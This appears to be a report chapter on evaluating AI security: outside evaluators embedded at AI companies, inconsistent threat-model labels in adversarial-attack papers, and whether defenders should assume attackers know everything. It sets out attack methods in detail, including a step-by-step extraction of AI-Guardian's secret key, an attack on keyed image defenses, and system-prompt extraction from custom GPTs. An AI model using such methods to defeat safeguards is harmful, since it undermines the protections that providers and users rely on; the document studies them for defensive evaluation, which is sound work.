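### Embedded evaluators

Testing a finished model can't answer some questions, such as whether its training rewarded the behavior that caused an incident. After the Hugging Face breach, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

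In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the promised access as comparable to an employee's. Evaluators would be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 that his company would do the same. The pledges did not settle the standards for access, reporting or funding.

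Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The fourth column lists the limits that the companies or the press have described.

| Company and evaluator | Staff and duration | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six people | Company hardware, office space, and internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
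| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models, some unreleased; training data; records of flagged behavior | OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to and can withhold information |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI, METR | Two assessments | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
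| OpenAI, Goodfire | Not specified | Models during training runs | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the information and publish their conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio works with Anthropic on a lower tier, where it needs approval to publish.

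METR's staff can probably learn far more about how Anthropic trains and monitors its models than any of Astra's three testers learned about OpenAI's. Yet METR's staff are gray-box under the NIST definition, because they aren't allowed to know the architecture. This may matter little for their purpose, since training records are more likely to show what caused an incident than the number of layers is.

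OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for matters such as employee discussions and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors get access to what each evaluation needs, which can include model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

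Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. She argues that interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

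Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Casper and colleagues had called for this kind of disclosure in 2024, since readers who don't know what the auditors could see can't tell whether a lack of findings means there was nothing to find.

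## What research papers mean by "black-box" and "gray-box"

Research papers rarely describe an attacker as fully as the agreements with outside testers do. Most use one of the three labels, and readers rely on it to judge which attackers a result applies to. But papers label the same attacker differently, and they also use one label for attackers who have little in common.

### One attacker, three names

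In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used the term "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who has a complete copy of a classifier but doesn't know that its owner has added a defense. Later papers that propose defenses use different names for this attacker.

The defense in *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) trains many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, such as by rotation or shifting, and combines their answers. The paper keeps Carlini and Wagner's term "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who knows the exact architecture and parameters of the original classifier but is "not even aware that a defense is in place".

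Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *DAFAR*, call the same attacker "gray-box". Their defense tries to rebuild each image from the features the classifier extracts, and rejects the image if the copy differs too much. The gray-box attacker knows the unprotected classifier but "is not aware that the defense method is in place".

*AuxBlocks* (Yu, Yu and Li, 2019) uses the terms "static" and "partial white-box". Its defense attaches small extra classifiers to the inner layers of a network and takes a vote. Static attackers "know everything about the model itself" but don't know it has any protection. They can still run a long search for an image that fools the original network, and are static only in that they don't adapt to the defense.

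This attacker has zero, partial or nearly full knowledge, depending on the paper. The table compares these papers' terms with those of *Divided We Fall*, which also proposes a defense.

| Paper | Name for an attacker who knows the model but not the defense | Meaning of "gray-box" | Meaning of "black-box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ATHENA* | Zero-knowledge | Knows the model and the defense, except for some of the ways it alters images | Knows that a defense exists and has some unlabeled training images |
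| *DAFAR* | Gray-box | Knows the model but not the defense | Knows neither the model nor the defense |
| *AuxBlocks* | Static, or partial white-box | No such category | Knows the parameters of neither the model nor the defense |
| *Divided We Fall* | No name | Has "some degree of knowledge" | Can send queries, but knows neither the model nor whether a defense exists |

Researchers also disagree about how much a test against this attacker proves. Meng and colleagues call it the weakest of their threat models, and run it because a defense that fails here will also fail against attackers who know about the defense. Liu, Yi and colleagues make it their main test, arguing that confidentiality and product packaging make it hard for attackers to learn everything about a model and its defenses. That is a reasonable argument for an attacker who knows part of each, but their attacker has the whole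 model and knows nothing about the defense. This assumption fits a company that puts a private filter around an open-weight model better than one that keeps its model secret.

Yu, Yu and Li tested both kinds of attacker on color photographs from CIFAR-10. Their network correctly classified about 74% of the images altered by a static attacker using a standard gradient attack, and about 55% of those altered by an attacker who knew about the extra classifiers. The two attacks may have differed in other ways, so knowledge of the defense might not explain the whole gap. But a reader who saw only the 74% figure, labeled "white-box", would think the defense much stronger than it is.

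### One name, four attackers

"Black-box" is even less informative, because it can describe any of these attackers:

- One who never queries the target. Demontis and colleagues' attacker trained a surrogate on data like the target's and received no replies.
- One who sees labels. Papernot and colleagues' attacker used them to train a surrogate, and the Boundary Attack uses them to search for a wrong answer directly.
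- One who sees scores, as in the main experiments by Ilyas and colleagues.
- One who attacks a surrogate trained on the target's own training data.

The number of queries an attack needs can depend heavily on how much of the model's output the attacker sees. Against the attacks by Ilyas and colleagues, a limit of 100,000 queries per customer would stop most attackers who see only the top label, but few who see every score.

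The last attacker on the list knows the most. Fenaux and Kerschbaum give an example from a paper by Madry and colleagues, who tested their defended network with three attacks that they called black-box. In one, the attacker used an independently trained copy of the network to create altered images. According to Fenaux and Kerschbaum, this attacker had the architecture, the training data, the training procedure and full knowledge of the defense. Only the weights were missing, so NIST would call this attacker gray-box.

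Meng and colleagues are more open about a similar choice. In one of their black-box tests, the attacker knows the original classifier's exact architecture, training settings and optimization method, and gets labels from the target for between 1,000 and 5,000 images. This is much more than the label "black-box" suggests, but they explain that they chose what they considered the strongest possible black-box attacker, and that their defense might have done better against one who didn't know the architecture.

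In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues wrongly describe Papernot and colleagues' well-known 2016 surrogate attack as using score-based queries. The attacker used only labels, even when a service also returned probabilities. A provider that relied on the NIST description might stop returning scores to block the attack, but it would work as before.

### What reviewers found in the literature

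Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023, 102 of them from major conferences. They sorted the attacks by four properties: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much information each reply contains, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

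These properties give 24 combinations, and half of them had no published attack:

| Attacker's own data | No queries | Labels | Top few scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a little unrelated data | Yes | Yes | One attack | Yes |
| Plenty of unrelated data | None | None | None | None |
| A little partly similar data | Yes | None | None | Yes |
| Plenty of partly similar data | None | None | None | None |
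| A little data like the target's | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Plenty of data like the target's | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |

The empty rows include perhaps the most realistic case, according to Suya and colleagues. Someone attacking a private medical image classifier probably can't get images from the same hospital, but can download millions of ordinary photographs.

The most studied case is an attacker who sends no queries and uses a ready-made surrogate trained on data like the target's. This attacker may have collected no data, but still benefits from the close match between the two training sets. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such attacks by the surrogate's training data. Otherwise, an attacker with an excellent copy of the target would be put in the same category as one with nothing.

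The "top few scores" column is nearly empty, even though commercial services often return just those scores. Clarifai, for example, returned scores for at most 200 classes. The only attack designed for this case was Ilyas and colleagues' attack that turned a picture of a dog into one of skiers.

Suya and colleagues tried to improve on the earlier attack by adapting the Square Attack, a random search that normally needs every score. Their attacker saw only the top score, tried to make the model output a particular wrong label and could send up to 100,000 queries. The adapted attack did much better than the earlier one as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, which uses only labels, usually beat both. An attacker who sees the top score also sees the label and could have used SignFlip, so the published results for this case had underestimated what such an attacker could do.

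Suya and colleagues found a similar problem in comparisons between attacks. Some papers report that a new attack beats an older one that was designed for an attacker with less information. In one case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack access to surrogate models, and this was enough to overturn the newer paper's claim. The original comparison had looked fair because both attacks were called "black-box".

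They also recommend comparing transfer attacks by running time instead of number of steps. An attack with faster steps can take more of them in the same time and succeed more often.

The review covers only image classifiers, but studies of language models can use the labels just as loosely. PoisonedRAG, for example, describes a "white-box" attacker who has no access to the language model.

An attacker can be described precisely and still not match any real one. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the powerful algorithms in research papers with the simple tactics of actual attackers. It combines a literature review with evidence from practice, including 100 "evasive" phishing pages and the entries to a 2021 competition in evading phishing detectors. If the paper is right, whether a model returns labels or scores matters little to many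 real attackers, because they don't run the algorithms that use either. What these attackers know about the people and software they target may matter more, and the terms "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" leave that out.

### Which attackers can be ranked

Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose replacing terms such as "black-box" and "gray-box" with a formal list of what the attacker can obtain. They treat each piece of information as an oracle, an imaginary device that answers the attacker's requests. For example, one oracle returns the weights, while another returns the label for any image the attacker submits and tracks how many requests remain. The oracles fall into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defense.

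An oracle A dominates an oracle B if the attacker can work out everything B would return from what A returns. More exactly, there must be an efficient program f such that

f(A(x)) = B(x) for every input x

An attacker who sees a classifier's scores has at least as much information as one who sees only its labels, provided both can send the same number of queries. If a classifier gives an image a score of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", a program can pick the highest score and return "cat". No program can recover the scores from the label, because another classifier might give the same image 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and also return "cat".

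Scores and architecture can't be ranked in this way. Suppose a spammer knows that a filter computes a weighted sum of three features but doesn't know the weights. The advertisement from the earlier example, with feature values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, scores 0.9 if the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, but 1.2 if they are all 1, so the spammer can't work out the score from the architecture. A score of 0.9 doesn't reveal the architecture either, since a neural network could also return it. Even unlimited scores might not identify the architecture, because a developer can add a layer that passes its input on unchanged, which changes the architecture but not the scores.

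This makes the ranking a partial order, meaning that some pairs of attackers can't be ranked against each other. An attacker with both the scores and the architecture ranks above one with only one of them. An attacker with the weights ranks higher still, because the weights are enough to compute the scores and identify the architecture.

The PDFrate attackers show the same pattern. The one who knew only the features ranks lowest, and the one who also had the training files and the classifier ranks highest. The two in between, who had either the training files or the classifier, can't be ranked against each other. The training files proved more useful in the experiments, but those covered only particular attacks on one target, and the result could reverse on another.

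The order is also a limited measure of danger. Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank the weights strictly above scores and architecture together, because many different sets of weights can fit any finite number of replies from a nonlinear model. They acknowledge that this doesn't hold for a linear model, where an attacker in the lower position can recover the weights with enough queries, as four queries did for the spam filter. The order also doesn't show how much an extra piece of information helps.

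Filling in the list correctly also takes care. When Fenaux and Kerschbaum break down the Madry paper, they list one attacker in their table as having no information about the defense, but in their text they describe the same attacker as having full knowledge of it.

### When data makes up for missing weights

Fenaux and Kerschbaum used their categories to compare recent attacks on image classifiers. They collected 83 papers, mostly published from 2022 onward, and kept 20 after judging their quality and relevance. None of the 83 papers used information about a defense. Most of the transfer attacks they compared used the target's training procedure to build surrogates, but the papers didn't list this procedure as something the attacker knew.

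The table shows four of the attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attackers in the last two rows didn't query the target and had only a set of architectures that it might use.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Other information | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixle | Scores | None | 100% |
| SSAH | Weights | Data like the target's | 99.96% |
| AEG | Possible architectures | The target's training data, loss function and optimizer | 92.62% |
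| BIA | Possible architectures | Other data and the training procedure | 47.19% |

An attacker with neither the weights nor any replies from the model came within 7.3 percentage points of the best white-box attack, apparently by using the target's training data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought, and that the value of information depends on what else the attacker has. For example, training data adds little for an attacker who has the weights but can be crucial for one who doesn't.

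The evidence that attackers without similar data do much worse is weaker. Fenaux and Kerschbaum cite the 47.19% result as the clearest example, but elsewhere in the paper they call it unreliable because the attack was tested on a custom model. They took the success rates from the original papers, which often used different targets and different limits on how much an image could change. BIA and SSAH are also different algorithms, so some of the gaps in the table may be unrelated to what the attacker knows.

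The results for defended classifiers show that such comparisons can be misleading. AEG had an average success rate of 47.52%, higher than the 42.13% of the best white-box attack in the comparison, but the two attacks faced different sets of classifiers. On the classifier that Madry and colleagues had defended with adversarial training, AEG raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. Good data therefore substitutes for the weights much better when the target has no defense.

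Fenaux and Kerschbaum point out that the success rate also counts images the classifier would have misclassified anyway. They suggest squaring the error rate with the attack and subtracting the square of the error rate without it. A score of 1 would mean the attack had turned a perfect classifier into one that is always wrong. For the Madry classifier, the score is 0.216² − 0.129² = 0.03.

### What a paper should state

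These reviews suggest that a paper on an attack or a defense should state the following, whichever label it uses:

- What the attacker knows about the model: nothing, a set of possible architectures, the exact architecture or the weights.
- What data the attacker has, how much of it, and how closely it resembles the target's training data. If the attacker uses a surrogate, this includes the data and training procedure behind it.
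- Whether the attacker knows that a defense exists, how it works, and its parameters.
- What each reply contains, how many queries the attacker can send, and whether they can query the target before the final attempt.
- What the attacker can change, by how much, and how much computing time they have.
- Whether every attack in a comparison had the same information and faced the same targets.

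## Should a defender assume the attacker knows everything?

In their 2019 guide to testing defenses, Carlini and colleagues recommend preparing for an attacker who knows everything about the system except, perhaps, a small secret. But companies that offer a model only through an interface keep far more than that secret, partly for security.

### From ciphers to machine learning

Kerckhoffs listed six principles for military ciphers in 1883, and the one now named after him solves a practical problem. Suppose an army issues the same cipher machine to 500 units and the enemy captures one. The army has to replace all 500 machines if the cipher's security depends on their design, but it can simply change the key the next day if security depends only on the key.

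Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, stated the rule as "The enemy knows the system being used." In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it, as "open design", among their principles for protecting computer systems. Outsiders can examine a system built this way for flaws without weakening it, because its security doesn't depend on keeping the design secret.

Besides Kerckhoffs's principle, Carlini and colleagues give a reason for worst-case testing that applies even if no one attacks the system. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. Someone who knows the system can search for it directly. If a capable searcher finds no failure, that is strong evidence that chance events won't cause one either.

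Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a system can make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to figure out how it works. But they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it can give the owner a false sense of security and keeps out researchers who would have found and reported flaws.

### What makes an acceptable secret

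Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it meets two conditions:

- It is easy to replace, so that the defender can efficiently generate a new secret if the old one leaks.
- Nobody can extract it, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

Their example of a bad secret is a single random vector that a defender adds to every output of a neural network. Adding one secret number to every score from the spam filter would fail for the same reason. If a spammer knows that a message should score 0.9 and the filter returns 1.27, the spammer can subtract to find the secret number, 0.37.

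If a large model's weights leak, replacing them is expensive because the developer has to train the model again. Retraining may not help much either, because attacks often transfer between models trained on similar data, so an attack developed on the leaked weights could still work on the new ones. Extracting the weights is even harder than replacing them. Known attacks recover every weight of some small models, but only the final layer of large language models.

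Training data is hard to replace after a leak and hard to keep secret. A patient can't get a new medical history, and queries can show whether a record was in the data. Hall and colleagues warn that publishing only part of the weights, or allowing only queries, still carries a significant risk of exposing training data.

Each time a filter blocks a message, the sender learns something about its rules, so the rules stay secret only until someone has made enough attempts. The provider can often change them quickly, at least if they are ordinary code and not a trained classifier, and frequent changes can keep an attacker's knowledge out of date.

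System prompts are even easier to change, but an attacker can usually extract the new prompt the same way as the old one. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), a basic attack succeeded 80.2% of the time in extracting the hidden instructions of popular custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people have set up for particular tasks.

Random numbers that a defense chooses anew for each input meet both conditions, because knowing the previous ones doesn't help with the next query. They are therefore acceptable secrets, but a defense that uses them can still fail. Suppose the spam filter adds new random noise to each score, typically about 0.5 in either direction. A spammer who sends the same message 100 times and averages the scores will typically be off by only 0.05. Athalye and colleagues defeated a randomized image defense in much the same way. Attackers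 also defeated Data Sentinel without needing to know its random key, which was hard to guess.

### Can the weights serve as a key?

An approximate copy of a model's weights can be nearly as useful to an attacker as the real ones, whereas a modern cipher produces gibberish if even one digit of the key is wrong. One of the spammer's surrogates, for example, worked 88% as well as the filter's real weights. Many sets of weights work well enough for an attack, and an attacker with similar data can train one.

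Some researchers have therefore tried to add a real key to image classifiers. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, scramble every image before it reaches the classifier. One of their methods divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and rearranges the 48 color values in each block. The key sets the order, which is the same for every block, and there are about 10⁶¹ possible orders. They train the classifier on scrambled images, so it works well only on images scrambled with the same key.

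AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker has the weights and knows the method but not the key. Their best version encrypts half the values in each block of the image instead of rearranging them. On CIFAR-10, it was 92.30% accurate on ordinary photographs and 91.48% accurate on photographs the attacker had altered by at most 8/255 per color value. An undefended classifier was 95.45% accurate on ordinary photographs, but the same attack always fooled it. A classifier trained with a fast form of adversarial training was 83.80% accurate on ordinary photographs and 46.44% accurate on altered ones.

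They did try adaptive attacks, in which the attacker guessed keys, averaged over 30 different keys, or trained a surrogate with a key of their own. They also cite the two conditions for an acceptable secret, which their key meets only loosely. Replacing it means retraining the classifier. On extraction, they assume that the attacker never sees the classifier's outputs under the correct key, but a customer of a commercial image service would see those outputs with every reply.

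One of their results also shows that more possible keys don't guarantee more protection. In a third method, the key chooses half the values in each block to invert, like a photographic negative. Larger blocks allow far more keys, but a standard gradient attack succeeded 4.64% of the time with 4 × 4 blocks and 98.98% of the time with 16 × 16 blocks.

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a way to attack keyed defenses without the key. Their attacker has the classifier's weights and its training data. The attacker puts a trainable substitute, h, in place of the secret transformation and looks for the parameters ψ that minimize

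average of L(f(h_ψ(x)), y)

over the training images x and their labels y. Here f is the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and L is its error. The classifier can label the images correctly only if h prepares them in a form it can use, so its accuracy shows the attacker whether h is improving. The attacker then follows the gradient through f and h together, as if there were no secret.

A small version of this would work on the spam filter. Suppose the provider publishes the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 but secretly changes the order of the three features before applying them. There are six possible orders, and a spammer with labeled mail can try them all and keep the one that classifies the mail most accurately. With 48 values there are too many orders to try, but training can improve the substitute gradually.

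Rusu and colleagues report that this attack defeated an existing keyed defense, apparently the rearrangement of pixels in blocks, which their introduction cites to show that borrowing from cryptography is not enough. They also propose a keyed defense that fits a small neural network to each image, starting from a secret 64-bit number, and classifies the network's internal values instead of the pixels. The new attack worked better against this defense than other attacks did, but the defense still hindered it. They do not claim that the classifier is robust. Other researchers have continued to propose keyed defenses, as in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023).

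When the attacker can query the protected system, the key may leak, as Carlini showed in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023). AI-Guardian's designers publish a classifier but keep the key on their server. The key consists of a mask that covers some of the pixels, a pattern that fills the covered area, and a rearrangement of the labels. They train the classifier to give the rearranged label when it sees the pattern, and the server translates that label back. They argued that attackers would "need to hack the server" to get the key.

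Carlini's attacker had the published classifier and could see the server's logits for any image. The attack on images of handwritten digits has three steps:

1. Find the mask by sending a blank image and then 784 images that each differ from it in one pixel. If the logits don't change, the mask covers that pixel.
2. Work out the rearrangement of the labels from the published classifier alone. Training has linked each digit with the label that replaces it, so images of that digit are easiest to push toward that label.
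3. Recover the pattern by adjusting a guess until the published classifier gives the same logits as the server. The replies from the search for the mask are enough for this.

The attack takes 785 queries. Carlini tested its three steps separately, each on 100 models, and recovered the secret perfectly every time. With the secret known, ordinary gradient methods reduced the defense's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The mask would have been much harder to find if the interface had returned only labels, so how well the secret was protected depended on what each reply contained.

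### Good and bad hackers

Another argument for open design is that openness attracts researchers who find flaws before criminals do. Security experts have mostly relied on experience to support this claim. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, October 2026) tests the reasoning with a game-theoretic model.

In the model, good hackers report the flaws they find and bad hackers exploit them. Each hacker chooses one system to examine. An open system costs nothing to examine, while a closed one has a cost k. A hacker's chance of being first to find a flaw depends on their skill and on how many others are looking. Good and bad hackers are equally skilled, but bad hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, because selling or exploiting it usually pays better than reporting it. A hacker with a reward V for success chooses the closed system if

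V × (p_closed − p_open) > k

where each p is the chance of being first to break that system.

Suppose the chance is 0.6 for the closed system and 0.2 for the open one, where there is more competition, and k is 1. A bad hacker with a reward of 5 expects 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2 from the closed system and 0.2 × 5 = 1 from the open one, and so chooses the closed one. A good hacker with a reward of 2 expects 0.2 from the closed system and 0.4 from the open one, and so chooses the open one.

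Park and Park prove that in equilibrium, when no hacker could do better by switching, someone who breaks the closed system is more likely to be a bad hacker than someone who breaks the open one. In the simplest version, with two hackers and two systems, the proof requires the bad hacker's reward to be at least twice the cost of examining the closed system. If the cost is higher, the closed system may not be worth anyone's effort.

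Even when some hackers choose the closed system, it is less likely that anyone breaks it, so it could be safer overall when there are few hackers. With enough hackers, someone almost certainly finds a flaw in each system, and a bad hacker is more likely to find one first in the closed system. Park and Park calculated how many hackers are enough when 20% of them are bad. If bad hackers are on average twice as motivated as good ones, between 6 and 28 are enough, depending on the cost and on differences in skill. If the two groups are almost equally motivated, the number can be as high as 4,303. These estimates are cautious, so the real numbers are probably lower.

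### Does the model fit machine learning?

Park and Park don't consider what happens after someone finds a flaw. They count a system as more secure if good hackers are more likely to find its flaws first, which makes sense if the owner can then fix them. A company can block the wording of a reported jailbreak, but the same search may produce another that works. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but can't change copies people have already downloaded.

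Suppose good hackers are first to find the flaw in 85% of open systems and 60% of closed ones. If the owners fix every reported flaw, attackers exploit 15% of the open systems and 40% of the closed ones. If the owners can fix only a quarter of the reported flaws and attackers eventually find the rest, attackers exploit about 79% of the open systems and 85% of the closed ones. The advantage of openness falls from 25 percentage points to about 6. Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix could reduce that advantage further by helping attackers find the flaw sooner.

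Park and Park think their result would be stronger if good hackers gained less from reporting flaws that owners are slow to fix, because good hackers would then be even less willing to make the effort to examine a closed system. They are right about which hackers choose which system, but this doesn't settle how much a good hacker's discovery is worth.

The effort and expense of examining a system also differ in machine learning. Anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks in a closed chat model, but most outsiders can't look for flaws in its weights. Running a large open-weight model to examine it takes expensive hardware. Park and Park acknowledge that their result for large numbers of hackers may fail if every hacker has to pay a small cost to examine an open system, although they expect it to hold for realistic numbers.

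Their definition of openness includes how an owner treats researchers, such as promising not to sue them or paying them for reports, so a company can be fairly open in this sense without publishing its weights. It can also give selected testers access that criminals don't have, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. This makes finding flaws easier for good hackers alone, a case the model leaves out. Companies can also make this work harder for them. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws. Criminals can ignore such terms, while researchers who break them risk losing their accounts or being sued.

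Hall and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the game-theoretic paper, generally favor transparency, but they name several ways in which AI differs from ordinary software. Training data shapes everything a model does, so outsiders can't fully examine the system without that data, which may be private. Publishing the measure that a model optimizes can make the model less useful, because people will start to game it, and Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this in security. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity might be a better comparison than computer security, mainly because vulnerabilities in biology, like those in AI, are hard to fix. Biologists are usually more cautious than computer security researchers about publishing dangerous details.

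### The case for keeping a model behind an interface

A secret can be useful even if it fails both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions, because extracting it takes time and money. Restricting log-probabilities made learning the width of OpenAI's models about ten times as expensive. Attackers also did worse against MELON when they didn't know how it worked. Keeping the weights secret can have a larger effect, since texts that Hofer and colleagues optimized on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5.

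An attacker who can't test attacks elsewhere has to test them on the real system, where the provider can see the attempts, limit queries, look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and change the filter. Someone who has downloaded the weights can experiment with the model and retrain it unobserved. A provider that discovers a serious problem can update or withdraw a hosted model for every customer at once, but it can't take back published weights.

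Monitoring works only on behavior the provider can recognize. Competitors allegedly used thousands of accounts to copy Claude, and many of their questions looked ordinary. An attacker can also practice on an open-weight model that resembles the target and send the provider only the most promising attempts.

Testing against the worst case can also lead a defender to spend effort on the wrong problem. Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers often rely on simple tactics and don't compute gradients. Carlini and colleagues agree that the purpose of a test should determine its design. They would evaluate a self-driving car's vision system very differently from a spam detector whose attackers can't reach the model.

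Defending against the strongest attacker can make a system less accurate for everyone else. In AprilPyone and Kiya's comparison, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.45% to 83.80%. Suppose attackers alter 100 of every 100,000 images. The undefended classifier gets all 100 wrong, and the adversarially trained one gets about 54 wrong. The defense prevents about 46 successful attacks but causes roughly 11,600 extra mistakes on ordinary images. It is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least about 250 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That could be true of a system that guards a building, but probably not of one that sorts holiday pictures.

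Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic cited competitors as well as attackers when it explained why it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Protecting a product from competitors may be reasonable, but that doesn't show that secrecy makes users safer. Park and Park point out that companies with business reasons for secrecy have an incentive to present it as a security measure.

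### Testing with full knowledge without publishing everything

These arguments are mostly about what to publish, whereas Carlini and colleagues' rule is about what to assume in a test. A company can give its own staff or outside testers the code, filter rules and weights under a confidentiality agreement and still withhold them from the public. Hall and colleagues likewise say that their principles don't require an owner to disclose every detail of a system.

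A company could run each test twice, once with attackers who know the defense and once with attackers who don't. For MELON, the attackers' success rates differed by 19 percentage points, which is roughly how much protection its developers would lose if attackers learned the design. If the success rate rose from 5% to 95%, nearly all the protection would depend on keeping the design secret, and the company would need to know how quickly it could replace the defense. A test with only uninformed attackers doesn't show how much protection would be lost after a leak.

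What to publish can depend on the type of information. A provider can publish the general design of a filter so that outsiders can criticize it, and keep the current list of blocked phrases private because the list is easy to change. Researchers who find flaws can follow the usual practice in computer security, which Hall and colleagues describe as telling the developer privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. If no fix exists, the researcher has to weigh the benefit of warning users against the risk of helping attackers.

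Publishing a model's weights shows people how it works and also lets them run and retrain it. A company can reasonably keep its weights private and still test against an attacker who has them, because someone might steal the weights and the company could not change the stolen copy.
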